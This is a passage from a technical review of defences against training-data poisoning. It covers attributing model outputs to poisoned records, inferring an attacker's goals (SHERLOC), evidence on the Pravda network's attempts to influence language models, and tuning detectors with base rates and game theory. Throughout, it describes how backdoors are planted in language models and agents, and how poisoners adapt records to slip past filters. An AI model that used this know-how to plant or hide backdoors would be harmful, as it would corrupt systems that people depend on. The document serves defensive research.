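|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 9–29% | 4–6% |
| TracIn, normalised by layer | 38–61% | 5–9% |
| LESS, another gradient method | 61–80% | 5–12% |
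| RepT | 99–100% | 100% |

Normalising the gradients helped greatly with harmful answers but barely with the backdoor. GAS had worked nearly perfectly on text in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, but their language model had only 125 million parameters and the attack had no trigger. Their result may not carry over to larger models.

RepT can also score the individual words of a record, which may help to pick out a trigger phrase. But its score measures similarity, and a record can resemble an output without having caused it. The poison in these tests, such as harmful answers and false facts that replaced Canada with Korea, looked much like the outputs it produced. A method that looks for similar records could easily miss poison like that in Phantom Transfer, where answers about unrelated subjects made a model favour Ronald Reagan.

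*DataDignity* (2026) tests this distinction between resemblance and real support. It trained language models on an invented encyclopedia and tested methods for finding the document behind an answer. Some candidate documents were decoys that covered the same topic but lacked the crucial fact. When the question was disguised, for example as role-play, a trained scoring model placed the right document in the top ten 13.2 percentage points more often than the best existing method. Another method, which used the language model's internal activations and needed no such training, also beat text search in most of the tests. These experiments traced where knowledge came from, so an investigator would still have to show that the document was poisoned.

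*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to cause and effect by training the model slightly towards the suspicious text, and separately away from it, then measuring how the loss on each training record changes. The loss should change most on records that share something with the text. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, for style as well as facts. But the investigator has to run every candidate record through the altered models for each new incident, whereas RepT can store and reuse its descriptions.

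Both approaches are practical for a fine-tuning set but much less so for pretraining data. RepT needs a forward and a backward pass through the model for every record, which can take nearly as much computation as training on the whole collection once. *DebugLM* (2026) adds that tracing becomes unstable when a model goes through several stages of training with different data and aims, as most commercial models do.

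An investigator who has kept a checkpoint from each training stage could first test which ones produce the suspicious output, then search only the data used before the earliest of those was saved. The poison may still have entered at an earlier stage than the one where the output first appears. Hu and colleagues, for example, planted their agent backdoor in pretraining data but tested for it only after the model had learned to use a computer.

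## Inferring the attacker's goals and knowledge from the evidence

An investigator who has traced a wrong output to a set of poisoned records may still not know what the attacker wanted, how much they knew about the model, or what else they could have changed. An attacker's goal, knowledge and capability determine the attack, so the investigator has to work backward from the poisoned records to the combinations that would have produced them. Several combinations often fit the records equally well.

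### Working backwards from an attack

SHERLOC, the framework of Choi and colleagues, puts this problem in mathematical form. It covers attacks on a finished model, in which the attacker alters the inputs and leaves the training data alone. Let $\mathcal K$ be what the attacker believes about the model, $\mathcal C$ the changes the attacker can make, and $\mathcal O$ the attacker's goal. The attacker's best change $\alpha$ to a clean input $x$ is

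$$\alpha_{\text{best}}(x;\mathcal K,\mathcal C,\mathcal O)=\arg\max_{\alpha\in A_{\mathcal C}}\; g_{\mathcal O}(f_{\mathcal K},x,\alpha)$$

Here $A_{\mathcal C}$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, $f_{\mathcal K}$ is the function the attacker thinks the model computes, and $g_{\mathcal O}$ is the gain, which rises as the output moves the way the attacker wants. The real model does not appear in the formula, so an attacker who is wrong about the model makes the change that would work best if they were right.

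The defender has $k$ observed changes $\alpha_i$, along with the clean input $x_i$ behind each, and looks for the combination of $\mathcal K$, $\mathcal C$ and $\mathcal O$ that makes the total distance $T$ between the predicted and the observed changes as small as possible:

$$T(\mathcal K,\mathcal C,\mathcal O)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert \alpha_{\text{best}}(x_i;\mathcal K,\mathcal C,\mathcal O)-\alpha_i\rVert$$

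To test one candidate attacker, the defender must solve the forward problem $k$ times. If the total distance is zero, the candidate would have made exactly the observed changes, but other candidates might have made them too. Choi and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable for linear models. For any attack, if any two of the attacker's knowledge, capability and goal are fixed, whatever their values, some value of the third makes the attack optimal. A defender who knew exactly what the attacker believed and could do still couldn't deduce the goal from one attack.

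The proof is shortest for capability. Suppose the attacker's limit applies to the same quantity that the attacker wants to maximise. Then all changes that reach the limit, including the observed one, are equally good for the attacker. This explanation is fairly weak, because the observed change only ties with many others. For goal and knowledge, the proof constructs a value that gives the observed change the greatest effect, which requires certain matrices to be invertible.

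Attackers with different beliefs and goals can choose the same attack. In a small example, a model has two inputs and two outputs, and an attacker can change the inputs by $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ as long as $\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2\le 1$. One attacker believes that the model doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged, and values both outputs equally. This attacker maximises $(2\alpha_1)^2+\alpha_2^2$. Another believes that the model leaves both inputs unchanged, but gives the first output four times as much weight, and so maximises $4\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2$. The two expressions are equal, so both attackers change the first input by one unit and leave the second alone.

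The attacker's capability can lead to the same result. Suppose an attacker values both outputs equally and believes the model leaves the inputs unchanged, but finds the second input twice as hard to alter, so that the limit is $\alpha_1^2+4\alpha_2^2\le 1$. The best choice is again to change the first input by one unit and leave the second unchanged.

Watching these attackers for longer would not help. In a linear model, a given change has the same effect whatever the original input $x$ was, so all three attackers make the same change every time.

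### What SHERLOC recovered

Polynomial models, which also use products of inputs, give the defender more information. The effect of a change depends on the input, so the attacker's best change varies between cases, and each observed attack can rule out some candidates.

Choi and colleagues scored how well SHERLOC recovered each attribute of the attacker. A score of 1 means the inference was as good as knowing the truth, 0 means it was no better than the defender's starting guess, and a negative score means it was worse. The table gives the results on synthetic data. In every case, the inferred attacker reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.95.

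| Part of the attacker | Linear model, 2 inputs | Linear model, 16 inputs | Polynomial model, 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Goal | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.64–0.72 |

These figures are favourable because the researchers report the best version of the method for each setting. For capability in linear models, they also told the defender how unequal the attacker's abilities were, though not which inputs were easy to change.

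The attacker's knowledge was the hardest part to recover from polynomial models, and more evidence barely helped. With 12 inputs, the score was 0.46 to 0.48 after 100 observed attacks and 0.49 to 0.50 after both 1,000 and 5,000.

Results on real data were less consistent. For a polynomial model that recognises digits from pen movements, SHERLOC scored 0.87 to 0.95 on the goal but only 0.19 to 0.49 on capability. The capability score was −4.4 for a similar model of breast cancer data and −11.7 for a linear model of the same data, even though in the linear case the inferred attacker reproduced the attacks perfectly.

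An inaccurate inference about the attacker can still improve the defence. The researchers compared models trained to resist a starting guess at the attacker, the attacker SHERLOC inferred, and the true attacker. When SHERLOC inferred the attacker's knowledge, the defence gained 89% to 100% of the benefit of knowing the truth. A linear model trained on the digits gained 95% to 97%, although SHERLOC had learned almost nothing about what the attacker really believed. When SHERLOC inferred the goal, the defence gained 72% to 105%, compared with 15% to 20% for a defender who had the same background information but no observed attacks.

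This is because a defence only has to anticipate what the attacker does, and the candidates that fit the evidence would mostly do the same thing. However, even knowing the true attacker improved the defence's score by only 0.02 to 0.065 on the classification tasks. For capability, the benefit was too small to measure SHERLOC's share of it.

### How much of this applies to poisoning

Choi and colleagues leave attacks on training data to future work, so any application to poisoning is supported only by argument. The problem has the same structure. The two-level formula for poisoning describes how an attacker with gain $G$, limits $\Delta$ and certain beliefs about training chooses the poisoned set $D_p$. The investigator works backward, starting with $D_p$, or as much of it as the search recovered, and asking which gain, limits and beliefs would have led to that choice.

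The same ambiguity arises here. In the extreme case, an attacker who could submit only one particular set of records would submit it for any goal it served at all. More realistically, suppose the false records are photographs of stop signs with a certain sticker, all labelled "speed limit". The attacker could submit the same records whether they want a backdoor that works on any sign with the sticker or care about one real sign that happens to have it.

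The distinction between reproducing an attack and identifying the attacker also seems to apply here. A defender can design tests around a hypothetical attacker who would have made the same records, without believing that this hypothesis describes the real one.

It is much less certain that the search itself would work. SHERLOC can solve its forward problem quickly because the model is simple and already fixed. For poisoning, the investigator would have to work out the best poison for each candidate attacker, which means repeatedly training models. SHERLOC also used up to 5,000 separate attacks, each with its clean original. A poisoning investigator often has only one attack. Its 250 documents are not independent observations, because the attacker wrote them together for one purpose. Inserted documents also have no clean originals.

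SHERLOC also assumes that the defender knows the general form of the attacker's calculation and only has to work out its numerical values. Many poisoners do no such calculation and just stamp a fixed pattern on some pictures or write documents by hand. An investigator who assumes that they chose every detail optimally could mistake carelessness for an unusual goal.

### Identifying the attacker's tools and substitute model

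It may be easier to find out how an attacker made the false records than why. Researchers began with altered test images, as DARPA had asked in its programme on deception. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, looked for traces in the statistics of neighbouring pixels and in the fine detail left after removing an image's smooth areas. They could identify some of the attacker's settings. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) also examined whether an altered sample reveals the algorithm, model and settings used to make it, with the aim of linking attacks to known groups. The paper predicted that the approach would extend to other kinds of attack but did not test this.

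The monograph by Yao and colleagues includes a chapter on inferring the model that an attacker used to compute an alteration. The chapter is based on *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023), in which Yao, Liu and colleagues built 135 image classifiers that differed in architecture, filter size, activation function and the share of parameters set to zero. They attacked these models with seven methods and trained a small network to predict each model's properties from the altered images.

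The table shows the average accuracy for the three finer properties, using one architecture on CIFAR-10. Each property had three possible values, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The "estimated alteration" comes from a second network meant to separate the attacker's changes from the picture.

| How the attacker found the alteration | Image only | Estimated alteration | True alteration |
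|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps (PGD) | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Gradient steps with a penalty on size (CW) | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| Gradients estimated from the model's answers (NES) | 41% | 59% | 83% |
| Random search (Square) | 39% | 44% | 44% |

A gradient depends closely on the model, so an attack that follows gradients contains much information about it. Random search uses the model only to check whether a change worked, so even the true alteration reveals little about the model. Accuracy also fell when the network was tested on a type of attack that was not in its training data. Training on four types together reduced this drop for every type except random search.

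If the attacker used a substitute model, the method identifies the substitute, so it could reveal whether the attacker had access to the victim's own model. But Yao and colleagues found that the network tends to confuse two models when attacks transfer easily between them. An attacker with a very good substitute would therefore be hard to distinguish from one with access to the victim's model.

The same approach might work on poisoned images if the attacker computed the changes on a substitute model, as in the clean-label attack that makes a dog look like a fish to the classifier. An investigator who finds the original image in a public collection could subtract it from the poisoned one to recover the true alteration, which made the largest difference in these tests. Flipped labels, stickers the attacker designed, and documents written by hand contain no such computed changes. All these results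 come from images that fooled a finished model, so the approach may not be as accurate on training data.

### Weighing hypotheses in a poisoning case

Without a tested method for inferring a poisoner's goal, an investigator can still compare explanations systematically, and it helps to list them before examining the evidence closely. At least one should involve no attacker, since labelling mistakes, natural shortcuts and ordinary spam can all look like poisoning. Another should be that someone is trying to frame an innocent party. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists states, criminals, competitors, insiders and people with few resources as plausible attackers, so an investigator rarely has good reason to start with high confidence in one suspect.

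The investigator then considers how well each hypothesis explains the evidence.

| Evidence | What it may indicate | Another explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A goal, if the affected inputs all concern one company, person or topic | Genuine records on that subject are few or hard to label |
| Triggers | Who will activate the backdoor: a phrase that users type themselves points to an attack on those users, and a rare string to an attacker who will supply the input | A standard phrase in the source material, or a natural shortcut |
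| Timing | Knowledge of the pipeline, if records arrive just before each data collection | A news event or a scheduled upload |
| Format | Inside knowledge, if the records match a private template; possibly the attacker's tools | The template leaked, or public datasets use something similar |
| Source accounts | Capability, from the number, age and permissions of the accounts | An organisation registered many members at once |

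No single row is conclusive. For example, an attacker might choose a rare trigger string only to keep people from activating the backdoor by accident.

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a starting estimate with new evidence. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose a spam filter has started to block one company's emails, and an investigator has traced this to 50 messages that users reported as spam. The investigator initially gives a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that a rival company filed the reports. The investigator then learns that the 50 accounts that filed them were all created in the same week. The investigator thinks this would happen 30% of the time if the rival were responsible and 5% otherwise, so it is six times as likely under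 the hypothesis. Multiplying the initial odds by six gives 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%.

The answer depends heavily on a number that can only be estimated. If the accounts were only twice as likely to share an age under the hypothesis as otherwise, the answer would be 33%. A range is therefore better than a single figure.

Another danger is counting the same fact twice. If all 50 reports also came from one internet address, that would be little evidence of who the attacker was, because a single person who opened all the accounts in one week would probably have used one address anyway. Multiplying the odds by six again would wrongly raise the probability to 90%.

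### Planted clues

Attackers can leave false clues. Shan and colleagues left this "false flag" problem unsolved in their work on tracing. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) discusses the problem for computer intrusions, where an analyst has to consider explicitly whether the evidence is a deception.

In the spam example, the investigator could add the hypothesis that somebody is framing the rival company. Say this has a starting probability of 10%, which leaves 70% for all other explanations. A person framing the rival would also need new accounts, so the evidence is 30% likely in that case too. The probability that the rival did it is now

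$$\frac{0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.3+0.1\times 0.3+0.7\times 0.05}=0.48$$

The probability of the framing hypothesis rises to 24%. The rival is still twice as likely as the framer, because the age of the accounts is equally likely under both hypotheses.

Evidence is more useful when it is hard to fake. Anyone can put a company's name in a file or write in its house style, but it is much harder to use accounts with years of normal activity or include details that only the company's staff knew. A conspicuous clue is more suspect when the attacker hid everything else well.

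It is hard to tell from past cases how often such clues mislead people. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* reports a shortage of cases in which researchers know for certain who was responsible. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution for poisoning as immature and costly.

### From the technical goal to the motive

Even if investigators were certain of the attacker's technical goal, they would not know the motive. In the spam example, the technical goal is to block one company's emails. A rival might want this for profit and a former employee for revenge, while a security researcher might only want to show that it can be done. All of them could submit the same 50 reports. Investigators can learn from the records what the attacker wanted the model to do, but they usually need other evidence, such as payments, messages or testimony, to find out why.

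An attacker's habits may provide some information that lies between the two. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied intrusions into computers. They turned system logs into sequences of actions, such as downloading a tool or deleting evidence, and assumed that the attacker chose actions $a$ in situations $s$ to maximise a weighted sum

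$$R(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

Each $\phi$ represents something an attacker might care about, such as causing damage, avoiding detection or staying in the system for a long time. The method finds the weights $w$ that best explain the observed sequence. An attacker who deletes every trace but does little damage would get a high weight for avoiding detection and a low one for causing damage.

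Shinde and Doshi argue that such preferences change less than an attacker's tools, so they might help link separate attacks. But the true preferences are usually unknown, and the researchers could only check whether two versions of the method agreed. Both versions could agree and still be wrong if they share a false assumption. Upload histories or edit logs might allow a similar analysis of poisoners, but the study did not attempt one.

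### What is known about the Pravda network

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, shows how hard it is to infer a goal in practice. Several organisations believe its operators want to influence language models, a practice they call "LLM grooming". In the terms used here, that would be a steering attack through training data.

The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites in the network, on 182 domains and subdomains. The sites only copy articles and posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels and translate them automatically. From a 48-hour sample of ten randomly chosen sites, the report estimated that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate is rough because one site supplied over half the articles in the sample, and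 it is probably too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one about the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found 207 false claims on the network, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

The material has also reached a major source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 of the network's English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl adds roughly two billion pages with each monthly release, so even 40,000 articles are a tiny share of the archive.

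Nobody has shown that a model learned from these articles. DFRLab tested memorisation by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the start of an article and checking whether it produced the rest, but the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. In the same test on other campaigns, the model reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site in the Doppelgänger campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The Doppelgänger result does not prove that the pages were absent from the training data, because a model can learn from text without memorising it, but it does mean that finding a page in an archive is not evidence that the page affected a model.

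DFRLab also cites the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, but that finding was for a backdoor with a trigger phrase. It provides little evidence about whether the network could shift a model's opinions on a subject as widely discussed as the war in Ukraine.

### Chatbots that repeat the network's claims

Much of the public debate has been about chatbots' answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had identified it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% linked to the network's sites.

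All 34 answers with such links came from narrow questions about claims that the mainstream press had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics with so little reliable information that a search finds mainly unreliable sources. They used only 13 questions, ten of them narrow, but later results fit the explanation fairly well. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two newer models only on topics with a data void, and about 70% of the answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites.

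The three percentages therefore differ largely because the researchers asked different questions. They are also weak evidence about training data, because chatbots that search the web can find a page without having been trained on it.

A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), suggests that the network plays a minor part even in search. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were openly Russian state media and institutions. Such citations did not increase before the election, so the researchers mainly blame how assistants choose sources, not coordinated interference. The timing is weaker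 evidence about training data, because material added to a training set may take many months to affect a public model.

None of these studies can show what the operators wanted. An attempt to influence language models can fail, and a chatbot can repeat propaganda written only for human readers.

### What the network's operators may have wanted

The American Sunlight Project considers three explanations. The operators may be trying to influence language models, or they may simply want to saturate the internet with their material. Or they may hope to exploit the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable after seeing it repeatedly, especially from sources that seem independent. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that securing funding may be another motive, because Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

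The table compares how well the main observations fit an intention to influence models and an intention to reach people, either directly or through search engines.

| Observation | Aimed at language models | Aimed at people |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of copied and translated articles | Expected | Expected |
| No search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling | Expected | Surprising, unless the operators just built the sites cheaply |
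| A sitemap that helps crawlers find every page | Expected | Expected, because search engines use sitemaps too |
| Operation since early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT | Somewhat surprising | Expected |
| Sites for particular countries and regions | Possible | Expected |

The strongest evidence that the operators were targeting models is that the sites are hard for people to use. The network's founding date suggests that this wasn't its original purpose, although the operators could have adopted it when they expanded the network. The local sites suggest that the operators were interested in human audiences. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of 150 sites were in Russian and had names that referred to regions of Ukraine.

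The closest thing to a statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. According to The Decoder, he told a conference that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI". The remark shows that Dougan was thinking about the method, but it does not establish what the network's operators planned.

The American Sunlight Project wrote in 2025 that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. A year later, DFRLab said the network was "almost certainly" meant to shape some models' answers. The main new evidence was that Common Crawl had archived far more of the articles, but this would also have happened if the operators cared only about search engines. In intelligence reporting, "almost certainly" usually means a probability of at least 95%. Someone who started at even odds that the network was meant to shape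 models' answers, and judged the unusable pages four times as likely if it was, would reach only 80%, before allowing for the founding date.

It is therefore plausible that the operators intended to influence models, and perhaps likely for the more recent expansion, but the public evidence does not make it almost certain. The explanations are also compatible with one another. Once the operators have automated the copying, the same articles can reach readers, search engines and training sets with almost no extra effort, so an operator with any or all of these goals would do much the same thing.

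To tell the explanations apart, investigators would need evidence that is likely under only one of them. One example would be pages that the sites show to AI companies' crawlers but not to search engines or human visitors. Internal plans to measure success by chatbots' answers would be stronger evidence. A developer who considers the network's articles unreliable can exclude its domains from the training data without knowing why the operators created them.

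## Setting detectors by what is known of the attacker, and testing them

A description of the attacker is useful if it helps the defender decide which detectors to run, how suspicious a record must look before a detector flags it, and what to do with flagged records. An imperfect description can still be useful. In the SHERLOC experiments, defences built around an inferred attacker often worked nearly as well as those built around the true one.

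### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 records, of which 250 are poisoned, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags about 237 poisoned records and 9,998 clean ones, or about 10,235 in total. Only 2.3% of the flagged records are poisoned, and about 12 poisoned records get through. If $p$ is the poisoned fraction, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flagged records that are poisoned, called the precision, is

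$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem for software that looks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one innocent entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector, and that staff would soon learn to ignore a less reliable one.

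The same is true of the poisoned dataset. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would improve precision only from 2.3% to 2.4%. For half the flagged records to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.024%.

Precision measured on a benchmark can therefore be very misleading. Many experiments poison 10% of the data, and at that level 91% of this detector's flags would be correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports a drop of this kind for a detector that looks for economic announcements in market prices. On two sets of dates where announcements were common, 100% and 91% of its detections were real. On a third set, where only 10.5% of the dates had an announcement, 18.3% were real. The formula above predicted 17.7% for the third set, while averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%.

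Running a second detector on the flagged records can raise precision. If it catches 90% of the poisoned records and flags 1% of the clean ones, about 214 poisoned and 100 clean records remain, and precision rises to 68%. The number of missed poisoned records also rises, from about 12 to 36. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, an unusual clean record may well be flagged by both.

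### How many missed records matter

Whether 12 missed records are a problem depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker inserts $n$ records and the attack fails with $m$ or fewer, the defender needs a detection rate of at least

$$d \ge 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

Estimating how many records an attacker could place helps a defender decide what detection rate is needed. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, for example, failed with 100 documents but worked with 250. If an attacker inserted 250 such documents, a detector that caught 95% of them would leave about 12, which would almost certainly do nothing. Catching 60% would leave 100 and would still be enough, so the defender could flag only the most suspicious records and keep more clean data. But if the attacker could insert 5,000 documents, a 95% detection rate would leave 250, so the defender would need at least 98%.

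Other attacks need far fewer records. StingRay used only 16 pictures on average, so 12 might be nearly enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single record can plant a backdoor under certain conditions. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and the training settings, but none of the clean records. The poisoned record lies along a random direction in which the clean data hardly extends, and the trigger adds a multiple of that direction to an input. The proof requires the record's magnitude to grow with the number of clean records, so a distance filter might catch it. However, the attack worked in experiments with much smaller records, and the researchers did not study whether a detector could find them.

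| Goal | Could a dozen missed records matter? | Threshold | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Very unlikely in a large dataset | High, to spare clean records | Delete, then check accuracy on trusted data |
| Targeted | Yes | Low for records near likely targets | Have a person review them; trace any later error |
| Backdoor | Unlikely for the gibberish backdoor, but possible for others | Low enough to leave fewer records than the attack needs | Remove records that share the pattern; test the trained model |
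| Steering | Only if there is little genuine text on the subject | High for single records, lower for whole sources | Exclude or limit the source; compare the model's answers |

If every missed record does about the same harm, the defender can set the threshold by comparing costs. Let $c_m$ be the cost of missing a poisoned record and $c_f$ the cost of removing a clean one. It is worth removing a record with evidence $E$ when

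$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{poisoned})}{P(E \mid \text{clean})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{c_f}{c_m}$$

With 250 poisoned records in a million, $(1-p)/p$ is 3,999. If missing a poisoned record does 1,000 times as much harm as losing a clean one, the evidence has to be about four times as likely for poison as for clean data to justify removing a record. If it does ten times as much harm, the evidence has to be about 400 times as likely. This rule suits availability attacks better than backdoors, because one more missed document may make no difference to a backdoor until the total reaches the number required for it to work.

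### Choosing a response

Whether a flag is strong enough evidence to act on depends on the action. Deleting all 10,235 flagged records would remove about 1% of the dataset, which the defender might accept even though nearly all of them are clean. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 170 hours. A 2.3% chance that a record is poisoned would not justify accusing its supplier, but if the flags were concentrated in one supplier's data, that might justify an audit.

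If the model has already learned the behaviour, the defender's remedies depend on what the investigation found. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested two ways of removing a backdoor from a language model, and both worked. One trains the model to give normal answers to prompts that contain the trigger, so the defender has to know the trigger. The other trains the model not to give the poisoned answers, which requires the poisoned data.

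A defender who has neither might try to overwrite the unknown backdoor with a harmless one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 100 cases in which the harmless backdoor was successfully installed. The original disappeared in 56 of them, survived in full in 15, and remained detectable in an altered or weakened form in 29. The defender therefore has to test the repaired model.

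### When the attacker can see the defence

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed attacker, but an attacker who knows the detector can change the poison to evade it. Koh and colleagues did this and got past filters that had stopped every earlier attack they tried. Defenders can plan for this with a model from game theory called a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) sees it and responds.

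Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied this to spam. An email provider commits to a filter with parameters $w$, and the senders then rewrite their messages in the way that suits them best. If $B(w)$ is the set of the senders' best responses and $C$ is the provider's cost, the provider should choose

$$w^\star \in \arg\min_{w}\; \max_{R \in B(w)} C(w, R)$$

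The maximum is there because several responses may suit the senders equally well, and the provider prepares for the one that harms it most. The senders' interests are not the exact opposite of the provider's. A fraudster, for example, wants money and does not care how many other mistakes the filter makes. Preparing for the most damaging attack imaginable can therefore be too pessimistic.

In that game the senders react after training. Lu and colleagues apply the Stackelberg model to poisoning by making the attacker the leader and ordinary training the follower, which gives the two-level problem described at the beginning. If the attacker knows the detector, the game has an earlier move. The defender first chooses the detector, then the attacker chooses poison that passes it, and the training program fits a model to the remaining data. Solving this game exactly is impractical, but the defender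 can approximate the attacker's response by asking a skilled team to defeat the detector.

If the attacker can't see a detector's exact settings, the defender may do better by varying them unpredictably. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) studies the distance filter, which removes records too far from the centre of their class. Poison that passes the filter does the most harm just inside the limit, so the attacker places it there. The defender then gains by tightening the filter slightly, and the attacker responds by moving the poison inward. Eventually, the harm from losing more clean data outweighs the benefit of tightening the filter further. Except in rare cases, no fixed filter and fixed attack are best responses to each other.

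Ou and Samavi tested choosing the detector's setting at random on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. Choosing with almost equal probability between removing 5.8% and 15.7% of the records gave an accuracy of 85.6%. Choosing among three settings gave 86.1%, and adding more settings made little difference. Both results were better than any fixed setting achieved against an attacker who knew that setting.

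Many systems collect data repeatedly, and *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models this process as a repeated game. In each round the collector removes extreme values, and the attacker sees where the previous cut-off was. Further trimming is worthwhile only until the loss of honest values equals the harm from the poison. In a single round, both sides do best by being aggressive. If the game has no known end, the collector can respond to each round's behaviour in the next, and both sides may become less aggressive. Such restraint is plausible for an attacker who wants to bias a statistic for years, but less so for one planting a backdoor, who may need to succeed only once and has little reason to cooperate afterwards.

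### Choosing between two detectors

A defender may have to divide a limited budget between different kinds of attacker. Suppose there are two detectors with these detection rates:

| | Backdoor poison | Steering poison |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 10% |
| Detector B | 20% | 70% |

If $b$ is the probability that the attack is a backdoor, A catches $0.1 + 0.8b$ of the poison on average and B catches $0.7 - 0.5b$. A is better when $b$ is above about 46%. A defender who thinks a backdoor is 80% likely should choose A and expect to catch 74% of the poison. This assumes the attacker's goal does not depend on which detector the defender uses. An attacker who would be satisfied with either goal and learns that the defender uses A will choose steering, and A will then catch 10% of the poison.

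Choosing at random protects against this. If the defender uses A with probability $q$, the average detection rate is $0.2 + 0.7q$ for backdoors and $0.7 - 0.6q$ for steering. The two are equal when $q$ is about 38%, and the defender then catches about 47% of either kind. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) explains that, in general, the right mixture minimises the greatest loss an attacker can cause. But if backdoors were 80% likely and the attacker couldn't respond, the mixture's detection rate would be 27 percentage points lower than that of A alone.

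A defender who is unsure which type of attacker to expect, but expects the attacker to react to the detector, can also model the problem as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender assigns a probability to each type of attacker, works out how each would react to each detector, and chooses the detector with the best average result. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses this approach to protect groups of small power sources that an operator runs as one plant.

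The timing of the random choice also matters. With 250 backdoored documents, choosing a detector separately for each record would leave about 133 every time. Choosing once for the whole dataset would leave 25 if the draw selected A and 200 if it selected B. The average is the same, but 25 is well below the number that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, while 133 is between the number that failed and the number that worked. One draw for the whole dataset may therefore be safer against an attack that needs a minimum number of records.

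A defender who runs both detectors doesn't have to choose between them. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 92% of the backdoor poison and 73% of the steering poison. With a 1% false-positive rate each, they also flag nearly 2% of the clean records, or about 20,000 in a million. The random mixture is only worth considering when the defender can't tolerate that many false positives.

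### Detectors for one attacker or for any

A specialised detector can be very accurate when the attack matches its assumptions. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, defenders who knew the attack caught every record of a kind of poison they could describe, but missed most of the subtler poison. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that existing defences often fail outside the setting they were designed for. For instance, comparing a record's label with its neighbours' labels can expose clean-label poison but fails against another attack that carefully manipulates the labels.

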